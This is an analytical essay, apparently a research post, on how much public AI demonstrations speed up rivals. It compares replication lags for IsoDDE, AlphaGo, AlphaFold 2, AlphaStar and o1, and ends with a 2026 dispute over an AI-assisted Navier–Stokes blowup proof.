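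The 27-page report contains many results like these but hardly any method. According to *STORM* (2026), a paper on predicting binding affinity, the report gives a cutoff date for the training data but does not identify the data. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, told *Nature* that the models behind IsoDDE were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the company had no plans to explain how. He attributed the progress to a combination of computing, data and algorithms, an explanation general enough to fit nearly every advance in AI. IsoDDE's disclosure was close to a bare result and gave rivals less to work with than even DeepMind's 2020 talk on AlphaFold 2.

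The evidence is also weaker than it was for AlphaFold 2, which had passed a blind test. Isomorphic tested IsoDDE itself, and outsiders cannot run it, as the blog post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* points out. The report's antibody score for AlphaFold 3 equals the earlier published figure that Tamarind cites, so Isomorphic may have compared its own runs with other people's, as Tamarind did. When KAIST ran AlphaFold 3, the model scored 52.4% on antibodies instead of 47.9%, and 28.9% instead of 23.3% on KAIST's selection of the least familiar ligands. Differences of that size would reduce IsoDDE's lead but still leave it far ahead.

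Researchers disagreed about whether IsoDDE's advantage came from private data. Diego del Alamo, of the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried extensively to get access to pharmaceutical companies' unpublished structures before the report came out. Isomorphic says it trains on public and synthetic data and on sources it tries to license. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2 and now leads an organisation also called Boltz, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. He called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass". Knowing that IsoDDE works may not help rivals much if del Alamo's suspicion is right, since they can't get the same data. But if Corso is right, they know that better methods or more computing can take them much further than AlphaFold 3.

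### How close have others come to IsoDDE?

Aureka made the most explicit attempt to match IsoDDE. In July 2026, five months after Isomorphic's announcement, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) presented OpenDDE in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* and claimed that it predicted structures as well as IsoDDE. Preparing the data took five weeks and training took seven, so the project could have started after the announcement, although the paper does not give a start date.

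Isomorphic gave the team scores to aim for, but the methods and data came from elsewhere. OpenDDE builds on AlphaFold 3's published design, on Protenix and OpenFold3, and on data that other open projects had prepared or described. Its largest change is simple: it makes the entries in the trunk's pair table three times as wide, which triples the number of weights in that part of the network and multiplies its computation by about nine. Training took about 414,000 GPU-hours:

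414,000 / (24 × 365) ≈ 47 GPU-years.

This is about eight times as much as OpenFold's main run for AlphaFold 2, so few university laboratories could afford it.

The team also added a training target that rewards surfaces for fitting together. For two nearby points on different molecules, the program calculates

q = f_face × f_opp × f_gap × f_clash.

The first two factors are high when the surfaces face each other, the third when the gap between them is about right, and the fourth when the molecules do not overlap. Because the factors multiply, two surfaces at the right distance still score zero if one faces away. Training pushes the q values of the predicted structure towards those of the measured one. Nobody outside Isomorphic knows whether IsoDDE does anything similar.

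Whether OpenDDE matches IsoDDE depends on the task and on who ran the test. On FoldBench's antibodies, OpenDDE's developers report 70.0% for their model, compared with the 75.6% Isomorphic reports for IsoDDE. Tamarind's result for OpenDDE, 76.1%, would put it level with IsoDDE, while KAIST's, 59.4%, would put it 16 points behind. The OpenDDE paper claims IsoDDE-level accuracy in its abstract but later refers to a remaining gap.

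OpenDDE is much further behind on ligands. Its developers report 60.1% on FoldBench, and KAIST measured 55.3%, compared with 76.0% for IsoDDE. Hua and colleagues say they concentrated on proteins and antibodies and do not claim to have optimised the model for drug molecules. They had noticed that progress on one kind of target brought little improvement on the other.

KAIST's researchers came closer on ligands by combining models. Their program, SoupFold, translates the pair tables of AlphaFold 3 and three open models into a common form, averages them, and passes the result to one model's diffusion module. It reached up to 68.2% on antibodies and 67.7% on ligands, depending on which model produced the final structure, and both scores were better than any of the four models achieved alone. But on the 90 least familiar ligands, its best reported version only equalled AlphaFold 3's 28.9%. Isomorphic's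 figure of 50% comes from a somewhat different selection of targets, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The open models have made the least progress on this problem, which is the one that led AlQuraishi to compare IsoDDE to an AlphaFold 4.

OpenDDE's remaining errors come partly from how it ranks its own predictions. When it generated hundreds of sets of structures for each FoldBench antibody, at least one structure was acceptable in more than 90% of cases, but the top-ranked one was acceptable in only about 73%. Baker's laboratory had run into the same problem with RoseTTAFold. Isomorphic may have handled it better. On its own antibody test, IsoDDE's share of high-quality predictions rose from 39% to 59% when it ran with 1,000 different random starts, while OpenDDE's share on FoldBench rose only from about 28% to 34% with many more attempts. The two tests used different antibodies,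 so the comparison can suggest where Isomorphic's advantage lies but can't measure it.

Outsiders can hardly tell how far behind they are in predicting binding affinity. In November 2026, *STORM* noted that IsoDDE had the highest reported scores on several benchmarks but left it out of its comparison, because any difference might reflect undisclosed training data. *STORM* instead used Boltz-2 to represent programs of this kind.

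IsoDDE also keeps changing, which makes it harder to match. Jaderberg said in February that Isomorphic Labs already had other versions, trained on different data, for work with its partners. On 17 November 2026, the company raised $5 billion, partly to develop its models further, and it still describes IsoDDE as proprietary.

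## How much of the speed came from the demonstration itself?

Isomorphic Labs published IsoDDE's results with hardly any of the method, but in most of the earlier cases the method came out at about the same time as the result. The lags alone therefore don't show how much of the speed came from the demonstration itself.

### What rivals can get from a release

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the demonstration effect in general terms in *Information Hazards* (2011), years before AlphaGo. The paper lists ways true information can lead to harm, including the *idea hazard*, where a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. Bostrom adds that sometimes "the mere demonstration that something (such as a nuclear bomb) is possible" makes it more likely that someone will set out to replicate it and succeed. He deliberately leaves open how common or serious such effects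 are.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, warns that publishing test results could spur investment in weapons programmes. It repeats a saying that in the 1940s the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). But Ord also points out that teams in many countries had recognised the technology's importance in advance and were trying to build it. The US government also published an outline of its method, the Smyth Report, six days after Hiroshima. So even in this standard example, other countries learned about the method as well as the result.

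AlQuraishi applied the idea to AlphaFold 2 when he argued that knowing a solution existed had turned the remaining cases into engineering. That is a claim about belief, but a release can give rivals four different things:

1. Belief that the goal is reachable.
2. Attention and funding. Managers and sponsors hear of the result and want one of their own. Bostrom notes that drawing attention to a promising idea can matter even when the idea is already public, because people looking for something to work on face far too many options.
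3. A direction to search in. Rivals learn which kinds of approach work and can ignore the others. Bostrom's main examples of idea hazards, such as using fission to make a bomb, belong here, since they tell a well-prepared developer where to start.
4. The method, in enough detail to rebuild the system.

Even without details of the method, a result can convince other teams that a problem is solvable and draw attention and funding to it. These influences make up the demonstration effect. The result may also suggest which approach to try if everyone knows what kind of methods the laboratory uses. Bostrom's later paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* similarly distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about science, source code and data.

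How much each of these helps depends on who receives it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Code matters most to less capable groups, because capable ones can reconstruct it from the paper. By the same reasoning, a bare result should mainly help the few teams that could find the method on their own and haven't tried. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes a schematic diagram in which reproducing a capability takes less skill as its developers disclose more. The diagram is not based on measurements, so the Go and protein cases are useful for checking it.

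### When a team decides to start

A simple model shows why it is hard to infer the cause from the timing. Suppose a team starts a project if

p × V > C,

where p is its estimate of the chance of success, V is what success would be worth to it, and C is the cost of trying.

| Situation | p | V | C | p × V | Does the team start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | No |
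| The team becomes more confident | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| The project becomes cheaper | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| More confident, but success is worth less | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 18 | No |

When a team starts the week after a release, an outsider can't tell whether the second or third row of the table applies. A full paper raises the team's chance of success and lowers its costs by sparing it failed experiments.

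The cost can also fall without any new demonstration. In May 2026, the AI researcher Eric Jang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, thanks to AI that writes code, work that had taken DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now took a few thousand dollars of rented computing. Someone who builds a Go program today may be doing so because the cost has fallen.

It also helps to split p into two judgements:

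p = s × k.

Here s is the chance that the goal is reachable with present means, and k is the chance that this particular team could reach it if so. A demonstration raises s to 1 but gives little information about k. If a team had put s at 0.5 and k at 0.2, a demonstration would raise p from 0.1 to 0.2. With V at 100 and C at 20, the expected gain would then only equal the cost.

If belief alone raised p from 0.1 to 0.6, k must have been 0.6 all along, and s must have been 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. The team must have been fairly confident in its own ability but thought the goal was probably out of reach for everybody. Low values of s were common in 2015, when people expected that a computer would take at least ten more years to beat a professional Go player. High values of k are harder to find. Baek and colleagues write that AlphaFold 2's results raised the question of whether anyone outside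 a world-leading deep learning company could achieve such accuracy. They had no doubt that it was possible, but they didn't know whether a university laboratory could do it.

A demonstration can even discourage rivals (the last row of the table), because being second is usually worth less. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that the core field of structure prediction had been "blown to pieces" and that staying in it would be very risky for an academic group. He thought that once somebody has solved a problem, other researchers find it hard to justify solving it another way, especially when they want to publish.

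Withholding a system from rivals makes a replication more valuable to them and to everyone who would use it. Bostrom adds that trying to conceal an idea can itself suggest that the idea is valuable.

The model covers only the decision to start, but the lag also includes the time it takes to build the system. Knowing a direction or a method shortens the building time. Believing that the system can be built may help too, if it keeps a team from giving up after a bad result, such as the one Baker's laboratory got from its first two-track network.

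### Which of the four acted in Go?

The timing of Fine Art, Tencent's Go program, doesn't show whether DeepMind's result or its published method prompted the project. Tencent's Yao Xing proposed a Go program on the day DeepMind published both the Fan Hui result and the full method. Tencent made the project official soon after the Lee Sedol match, but the match may not explain that decision, because the team's working demo had already given the company a separate reason for confidence.

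Tencent probably had other motives as well. It founded its AI Lab that year, and by March 2017 the lab had more than 50 scientists and 200 engineers, according to Synced. Yao had also offered chess as an easier first project, even though computers had been beating world champions at it for almost two decades. So Tencent may have been looking for a game project anyway and chosen Go because of the news.

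DeepZenGo is slightly more informative because Dwango launched it on 1 March 2016, eight days before the match in Seoul began. The match therefore can't have prompted the launch of AlphaGo's closest early rival. Yoji Ojima's team relied on Dwango's servers and on the policy network described in the *Nature* paper, so funding, direction and method all contributed.

Superhuman Go programs were already well known when Leela Zero began in October 2017. An article on the AlphaGo Zero paper was titled *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* (Engelking, 2017). Gian-Carlo Pascutto could have started Leela Zero much earlier if he had only needed to believe that superhuman play was possible, but he waited until he could read the method.

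AlphaGo's 60 online wins around New Year 2017 provide the best test in Go of how much seeing a result helps other teams when the method is unpublished. Every team then knew that a far stronger program existed, but no outside team is known to have found the new method in the nine and a half months before DeepMind published it. That is a short time for a research problem, and few teams could have tried. Still, it suggests that this knowledge alone didn't speed teams up much.

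Hardware held people back too. On 5 January 2017, the day after DeepMind revealed who had won the games, McIntyre (2017) wrote in *it's alphago*, a thread on the mailing list for Go programmers, that knowing the recipe was different from having "an industrial-size kitchen". Google had designed its own chip for neural networks and made thousands of them available. The AlphaGo Zero paper didn't make computing cheaper, but it gave volunteers a known procedure that they could divide among themselves.

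Even with a full paper, other teams still have work to do to replicate a result. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), a case study of attempts to rebuild AlphaZero, treats DeepMind's Go programs as a prominent example of results that a traditional methods section is not enough to reproduce. Facebook's team had to find some settings by experiment, which supports this. But those gaps only slowed the team down, whereas nobody had been able to start without the method.

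### Why RoseTTAFold is the best evidence

Baker's laboratory had AlphaFold 2's results and an outline, but no paper or code, and came close to its accuracy in six and a half months. No other case combines so little disclosure with such a good replication. Baek and colleagues say the results "intrigued" them and prompted them to explore different combinations of the five ideas from DeepMind's talk.

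On consecutive days, the laboratory's researchers saw scores that showed such results were possible and learned which ideas DeepMind had used to get them. Most of the improvements across the laboratory's twelve designs came from developing those ideas. With the scores alone, the researchers would have had to choose them from a much longer list.

After winning a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Baker described another influence in a telephone interview with the Nobel Prize website, *David Baker* (2024). He called AlphaFold 2 "kind of a wake up call for me to the power of deep learning". His laboratory had spent many years on methods based on physics. On this account, AlphaFold 2 changed his view of deep learning. The result alone could have done so, without any details of the method, because DeepMind was well known for specialising in deep learning. But the laboratory had already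 built trRosetta, a deep network, before CASP14, so AlphaFold 2 must have persuaded Baker that deep learning could achieve much more than he had thought.

The laboratory also had a practical motive. After the talk, DeepMind did not say when other scientists would be able to use AlphaFold 2, and some feared they never would. A replication that biologists could run was therefore far more valuable in early 2021 than it would have been if DeepMind had released the code at the conference. This may partly explain why the laboratory built RoseTTAFold so quickly.

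Every group at CASP14 could see the same scores and hear the same half-hour talk, but only Baker's laboratory is known to have come close to AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind's paper appeared. For most of the field, a demonstration and an outline were not enough to do this within seven months.

AlphaFold 3 provides less evidence about the effect of a demonstration alone, because its full method came out with the result. IsoDDE is closer to a pure demonstration than the AlphaFold 2 result that preceded RoseTTAFold, but the open models' progress towards matching IsoDDE relies largely on AlphaFold 3's published design.

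### What was already on the way

Other groups might have reached the same results at about the same time without any demonstration. In Go, several had begun using neural networks more than a year before the *Nature* paper.

In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh published a network that predicted 44.4% of human moves on the KGS server. It consistently beat GNU Go, an older open-source program, without searching ahead. The same month, Chris Maddison and colleagues, including two who later helped develop AlphaGo, reported a network that predicted 55% of expert moves and beat GNU Go in 97% of games. AlphaGo's policy network reached 57%. DeepMind had therefore published most of what a rival needed to build a policy network 13 months before it published AlphaGo.

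In November 2015, Facebook's Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu presented Darkforest, which combined a policy network with MCTS. It reached about 5 dan on KGS, roughly level with the best existing programs. According to Synced, Darkforest finished second in the UEC Cup in March 2016.

So the direction was already public. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* slightly overstates this by claiming that AlphaGo's algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs", only familiar techniques with superb engineering on fairly standard hardware. None of the earlier programs had a value network as good as AlphaGo's, and DeepMind could train one only after working out why its first attempt had memorised the games.

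On 14 March 2016, during the Seoul match, a commenter on the computer scientist Daniel Lemire's blog (2016) guessed that without DeepMind, Facebook would probably have solved Go the following year. Facebook didn't release a program that could reliably beat top professionals until May 2018, even though it had been able to read DeepMind's paper for more than two years. The problem may have been harder than it looked from outside, or Facebook may have put less effort into Go once DeepMind had succeeded. If Facebook did cut back for that reason, the demonstration slowed down one of the teams best placed to repeat it.

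In protein structure prediction, too, other teams were working on parts of the eventual solution. Facebook's MSA Transformer, which learns from whole alignments much as AlphaFold 2 does, appeared in February 2021. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi judges that Facebook developed it while DeepMind was developing AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold uses a version of MSA Transformer's attention method, which would probably have been available in 2021 even if DeepMind had never entered CASP14.

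AlQuraishi's own group had spent two years using equivariant networks to refine structures, slowed by the computing the networks required, and found it "a bit painful to get scooped". He thought several laboratories would probably have published DeepMind's ideas gradually if the work had been spread over ten years instead of four. But no academic group had combined those ideas by 2020. Large university laboratories also have trouble working as DeepMind did, with a stable team of professionals pursuing one goal, because their students and postdocs keep leaving and need results under their own names.

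### How long would academics have taken?

Soon after CASP14, AlQuraishi told a friend that academic research would probably have needed ten years to do what DeepMind had done. The friend said two years, and AlQuraishi wondered whether he had been too harsh. After he read the full AlphaFold 2 paper in July 2021, his estimate was at least five to six years.

A different design from outside DeepMind matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy on single proteins in late 2022 or 2023, roughly two to two and a half years after the CASP14 results. Subtracting this from each guess gives the time that academics would have saved:

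| Guess for academics without AlphaFold 2 | Observed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (the friend) | 2 to 2½ years | None |
| 5 to 6 years (AlQuraishi, after reading the paper) | 2 to 2½ years | 2½ to 4 years |
| 10 years (AlQuraishi's first reaction) | 2 to 2½ years | 7½ to 8 years |

None of these savings measures the effect of the demonstration alone, because for most of the period other teams also had DeepMind's paper, code and weights. RoseTTAFold2, probably the first design to catch up, was even trained on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

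The guesses are also weak evidence. Two well-informed people gave estimates that differed by a factor of five, and one of them changed his mind twice in eight months. In 2018 the same expert had not expected AlphaFold 2's level of accuracy until the late 2020s. His later estimate was also for when academic work would have "added up to AlphaFold2", with all its inventions. A rival only needed to match its accuracy, which RoseTTAFold2 did without several of those inventions.

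To estimate how fast academics were improving on their own, AlQuraishi would compare the programs Baker's laboratory entered at CASP13 and CASP14, which were built before outsiders knew about AlphaFold 2. He warns against using RoseTTAFold's improvement over trRosetta, because RoseTTAFold already drew on what DeepMind had revealed. But much of the improvement between the two contests came from copying the first AlphaFold, so the academic trend after 2018 also includes help from DeepMind.

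A forecast made before the event avoids some of these problems. In 2018, AlQuraishi predicted that the field would reach a median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 at CASP15, in 2022. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* reports that the best group after DeepMind was roughly on track to meet that forecast in 2020. RoseTTAFold probably reached the range by mid-2021, since its laboratory's better human-assisted entry at CASP14 had averaged 66.9 and RoseTTAFold scored higher on the same proteins. If so, it was about a year ahead of the forecast.

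By this rough estimate, the results and the outline together saved Baker's laboratory about a year in reaching RoseTTAFold's level. Belief and attention account for only part of that year, and the MSA Transformer accounts for another part. But the forecast's range is so wide that the saving could be close to zero or considerably more than a year.

### The lags side by side

The table counts each lag from the release that the team mainly relied on.

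| Replication | What DeepMind or Isomorphic had disclosed | Lag | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | Full paper on AlphaGo | About 14 months | Probably the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| CGI | Full paper on AlphaGo | About 19 months | Close to Fine Art |
| DeepZenGo | Full paper on AlphaGo | About 20 months | Won 94% of fast online games |
| Golaxy | Full papers, including AlphaGo Zero | About 6 months | Won 28 of 30 games against top players |
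| ELF OpenGo | Full papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 6½ months | Beat four top professionals 20–0 |
| PhoenixGo | Full paper on AlphaGo Zero | Within 15 months | About level with Leela Zero in 2018 |
| Leela Zero | Full paper on AlphaGo Zero | 1 week for the code, about 2 years for the strength | Possibly the AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie |
| Minigo | Full papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | About 2 years at most | About level with ELF OpenGo |
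| KataGo | Full papers, plus other teams' code and weights | 20 months; 3 to 5 years | Slightly above ELF OpenGo; probably AlphaGo Zero |
| RoseTTAFold | Outline of AlphaFold 2 | 6½ months | Close to AlphaFold 2, but below it |
| OpenFold and similar copies | Full paper, running code and weights | About 1 year | Equal to AlphaFold 2 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Full paper, running code and weights | 1½ to 2 years | About equal on single proteins |
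| HelixFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1, Protenix | Full paper on AlphaFold 3 | 4 to 8 months | Below AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench |
| IntFold, ESMFold2 | Full paper on AlphaFold 3, later its code | 1 to 2 years | About equal on common tasks |
| OpenDDE | Results of IsoDDE | 5 months | Disputed on antibodies, far below on ligands |

In this table, the lags aren't shorter where more was disclosed. RoseTTAFold's team had only an outline to work from, yet took exactly as long as ELF OpenGo's team, which had two full papers, and less than half as long as Fine Art's. This doesn't show that papers are useless, because the teams were aiming at different levels of quality and started with different experience. The Go teams of 2016 had to learn deep learning or Go programming as they went, while Baker's laboratory had been near the top of its field for years.

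Differences in hardware alone can affect a replication as much as differences in how much the original team disclosed. Six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Facebook's ELF OpenGo was about 700 Elo points ahead of Pascutto's Leela Zero. Both teams had read the paper and were led by experienced Go programmers, but Facebook could use thousands of GPUs, while Pascutto depended on volunteers.

The 15 rows also contain much less evidence than 15 separate experiments would. KataGo learned from CGI, Facebook and Leela Zero, and OpenDDE built on Protenix and OpenFold3. All the rows go back to a handful of releases. Only three times did rivals face a new result for months without a full paper, and what they knew about the method differed each time:

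| Result without a full paper | What else rivals knew | What they achieved in that time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's online wins, January to October 2017 | Game records, and from May a remark about training | No known rediscovery of the method |
| AlphaFold 2, December 2020 to July 2021 | Five main ideas and a diagram | One laboratory came close |
| IsoDDE, since February 2026 | Almost nothing | Possibly a match on antibodies, none on unfamiliar ligands |

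Rival teams came closest to matching the original results when they had the most detailed outline of the method. I would expect this if knowing which approach to take helps more than knowing that the problem can be solved. I would be surprised if Baker's laboratory had got as far in six months with only a list of scores.

 

Three cases can't rule out other explanations, though. The laboratory that came close was one of the best in its field, outside teams in 2017 had far less hardware than DeepMind, and IsoDDE's rivals may lack the data it trained on.

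## Do other AI demonstrations show the same pattern?

People remember AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 partly because other teams followed them so quickly, so they may give a misleading picture of AI demonstrations in general. We can measure a lag only for demonstrations that were replicated. Suppose laboratories give ten demonstrations, and rivals match five of them within a year and never match the rest. The average lag among the replications would be under a year, even though a new demonstration would have only an even chance of being matched.

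The objection has limits, because the match in Seoul and the CASP14 scores made both systems famous before any other team had equaled them. But fame also attracts rivals, who may copy famous results sooner than obscure ones.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, OpenAI's o1 and the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations provide a partial check. In these three cases, rivals differed widely in how much they knew and how fast they moved. But all three are famous too, so they can't remove the bias that comes from choosing famous cases. Removing it would require listing demonstrations as they happen and following each one, including those that nobody copies.

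### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies that can reach hundreds of units and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own forces. Each player commands one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. In January 2019 DeepMind showed AlphaStar beating two professionals and outlined its method. The full paper followed in *Nature* nine months later, with pseudocode but without the trained weights. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that AlphaStar by then ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, but only when its training began with human games.

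AlphaStar does not search ahead as AlphaGo does, and ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and a strong economy can beat a player who overspends on defence. A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies without improving. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes DeepMind's solution, a league of programs. The *main agents* play against themselves and every other program in the league. *Main exploiters* look for weaknesses in the main agents, and *league exploiters* look for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to the version trained on human games, which kept the opposition varied.

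The league had 12 agents, and each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days:

12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days ≈ 46 TPU-years.

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating this would cost about $3.2 million in rented computing, not counting the runs needed to find good settings. AlphaZero's main Go run took 41 TPU-years, so the two projects were similar in size, although DeepMind used different generations of chip for them.

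Tencent, the maker of Fine Art, presented the StarCraft program TStarBot-X in November 2020, 13 months after the *Nature* paper on AlphaStar. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that the program could compete with expert human players after far less computation than AlphaStar had used. The program concentrated on Zerg, one of the three races. A month later the Chinese company inspir.ai described StarCraft Commander, which had beaten top professionals at a live event and had also needed much less computation than AlphaStar. Counting from the *Nature* paper, both teams were about as fast as the Fine Art team, which took 14 months.

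The Tencent team found that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's method failed with the computing power it had. To get the method working, the team had to add new kinds of league member and a search guided by hand-written rules, and use a lighter network, among other changes. In Go, Gian-Carlo Pascutto could keep DeepMind's method, shrink the network and wait longer. If a method stops working when it is scaled down, a team that can't afford the full scale also has to do new research, so the StarCraft results don't show how much of the obstacle was cost and how much was technical difficulty.

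Teams with little money stayed far behind. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes programs that played on a single map and could compete with some of the game's built-in bots. Even these took several days to train, which limited the number of experiments. The researchers left league training for later.

Lack of interest may also have kept the number of followers down. Go already had a community of programmers with their own engines, and many players who wanted a strong program to study with. A StarCraft program has fewer obvious uses, though the Tencent team suggested that players could practise against theirs. There is little direct evidence for this explanation, and there would also be few followers if most teams had decided against trying because of the cost.

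### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards for good results, and that the model improved with more training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training data. The announcement included a few complete examples of the reasoning, but OpenAI showed users only a summary, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

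DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks later. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, came out on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1. On the same day another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented Kimi k1.5. Both companies described their methods in papers. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, but not its training code or data. Moonshot kept Kimi k1.5's weights private.

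DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and compares them with one another:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes 16 answers. Four are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely.

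For a first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only this kind of training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came from simple rules, such as whether the final answer matched the known one, whether code ran correctly and whether the output had the right format. R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore trained in four stages:

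1. The model imitated a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It practised on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, including one for keeping to a single language.
3. It wrote many answers, and DeepSeek selected the best and mixed them with other material, such as writing tasks. The model then trained on this collection of about 800,000 examples.
4. It went through reinforcement learning again on all kinds of request, now also with rewards from neural networks that predict which answers people prefer.

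Many outsiders had guessed that o1 searched through a tree of partial answers, much as AlphaGo searches through moves. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) but gave it up, and Moonshot got its results without it. People who knew only the outline of o1 needed a simpler method than they had expected, as with AlphaFold 2's three-dimensional module.

The companies reported these scores, with o1's as DeepSeek gave them for the version of December 2024:

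| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, share of human entrants beaten) | 96.6% | 96.3% | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% | – |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points and the differences in the first row mean little. Both models matched o1 in mathematics and came close in programming, but R1 trailed in science. OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December.

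In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs) and suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. The company did not publish its evidence. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained text written by OpenAI's models.

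Copying can't easily explain R1-Zero's reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so a rival could collect only answers and summaries, and R1-Zero learned without worked examples. Outputs from older OpenAI models could still have improved the base model and given the later training a stronger start. OpenFold and RoseTTAFold2 had similar help from AlphaFold 2's predictions, but AlphaGo's rivals could not use the program at all.

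Even without distillation, the four months reflect DeepSeek's earlier work as well as the effect of the demonstration. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in work on mathematical reasoning. It may therefore have learned from o1 mainly that much longer training would improve results.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI started work on a famous mathematical problem because of a rumour, and solved it within days. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid with velocity u and pressure p, they are

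∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an outside force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress. When ν is zero, these become the Euler equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. Its official statement has four versions. Solving A or B means proving that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, while solving C or D means finding a blowup, with a smooth outside force allowed.

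Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had published a way to build such blowups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they stack infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force. The combined flow blows up, but the combined force is no longer smooth, so their results did not qualify for the prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, used AI models to remove this flaw for the Euler equations.

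| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
| 22 August | They have a version checked by the proof software Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and starts its effort |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes blowup |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes its Lean check and talks to Buckmaster |
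| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. After hearing that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, OpenAI set its new model to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of AI agents received versions A and B, and versions C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents also solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. This made Navier–Stokes look like the best prospect, so OpenAI moved agents from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public.

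Buckmaster doubts that the two efforts were so separate. He says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after hearing of the pair's progress. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he called the word "forced" a "bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was using an outside force. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. He says he does not know whether it used their data and is accusing nobody, but he wants an independent investigation.

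OpenAI first conceded that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company then told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August, but the pair had been working for most of a year, so the denial doesn't cover their earlier drafts.

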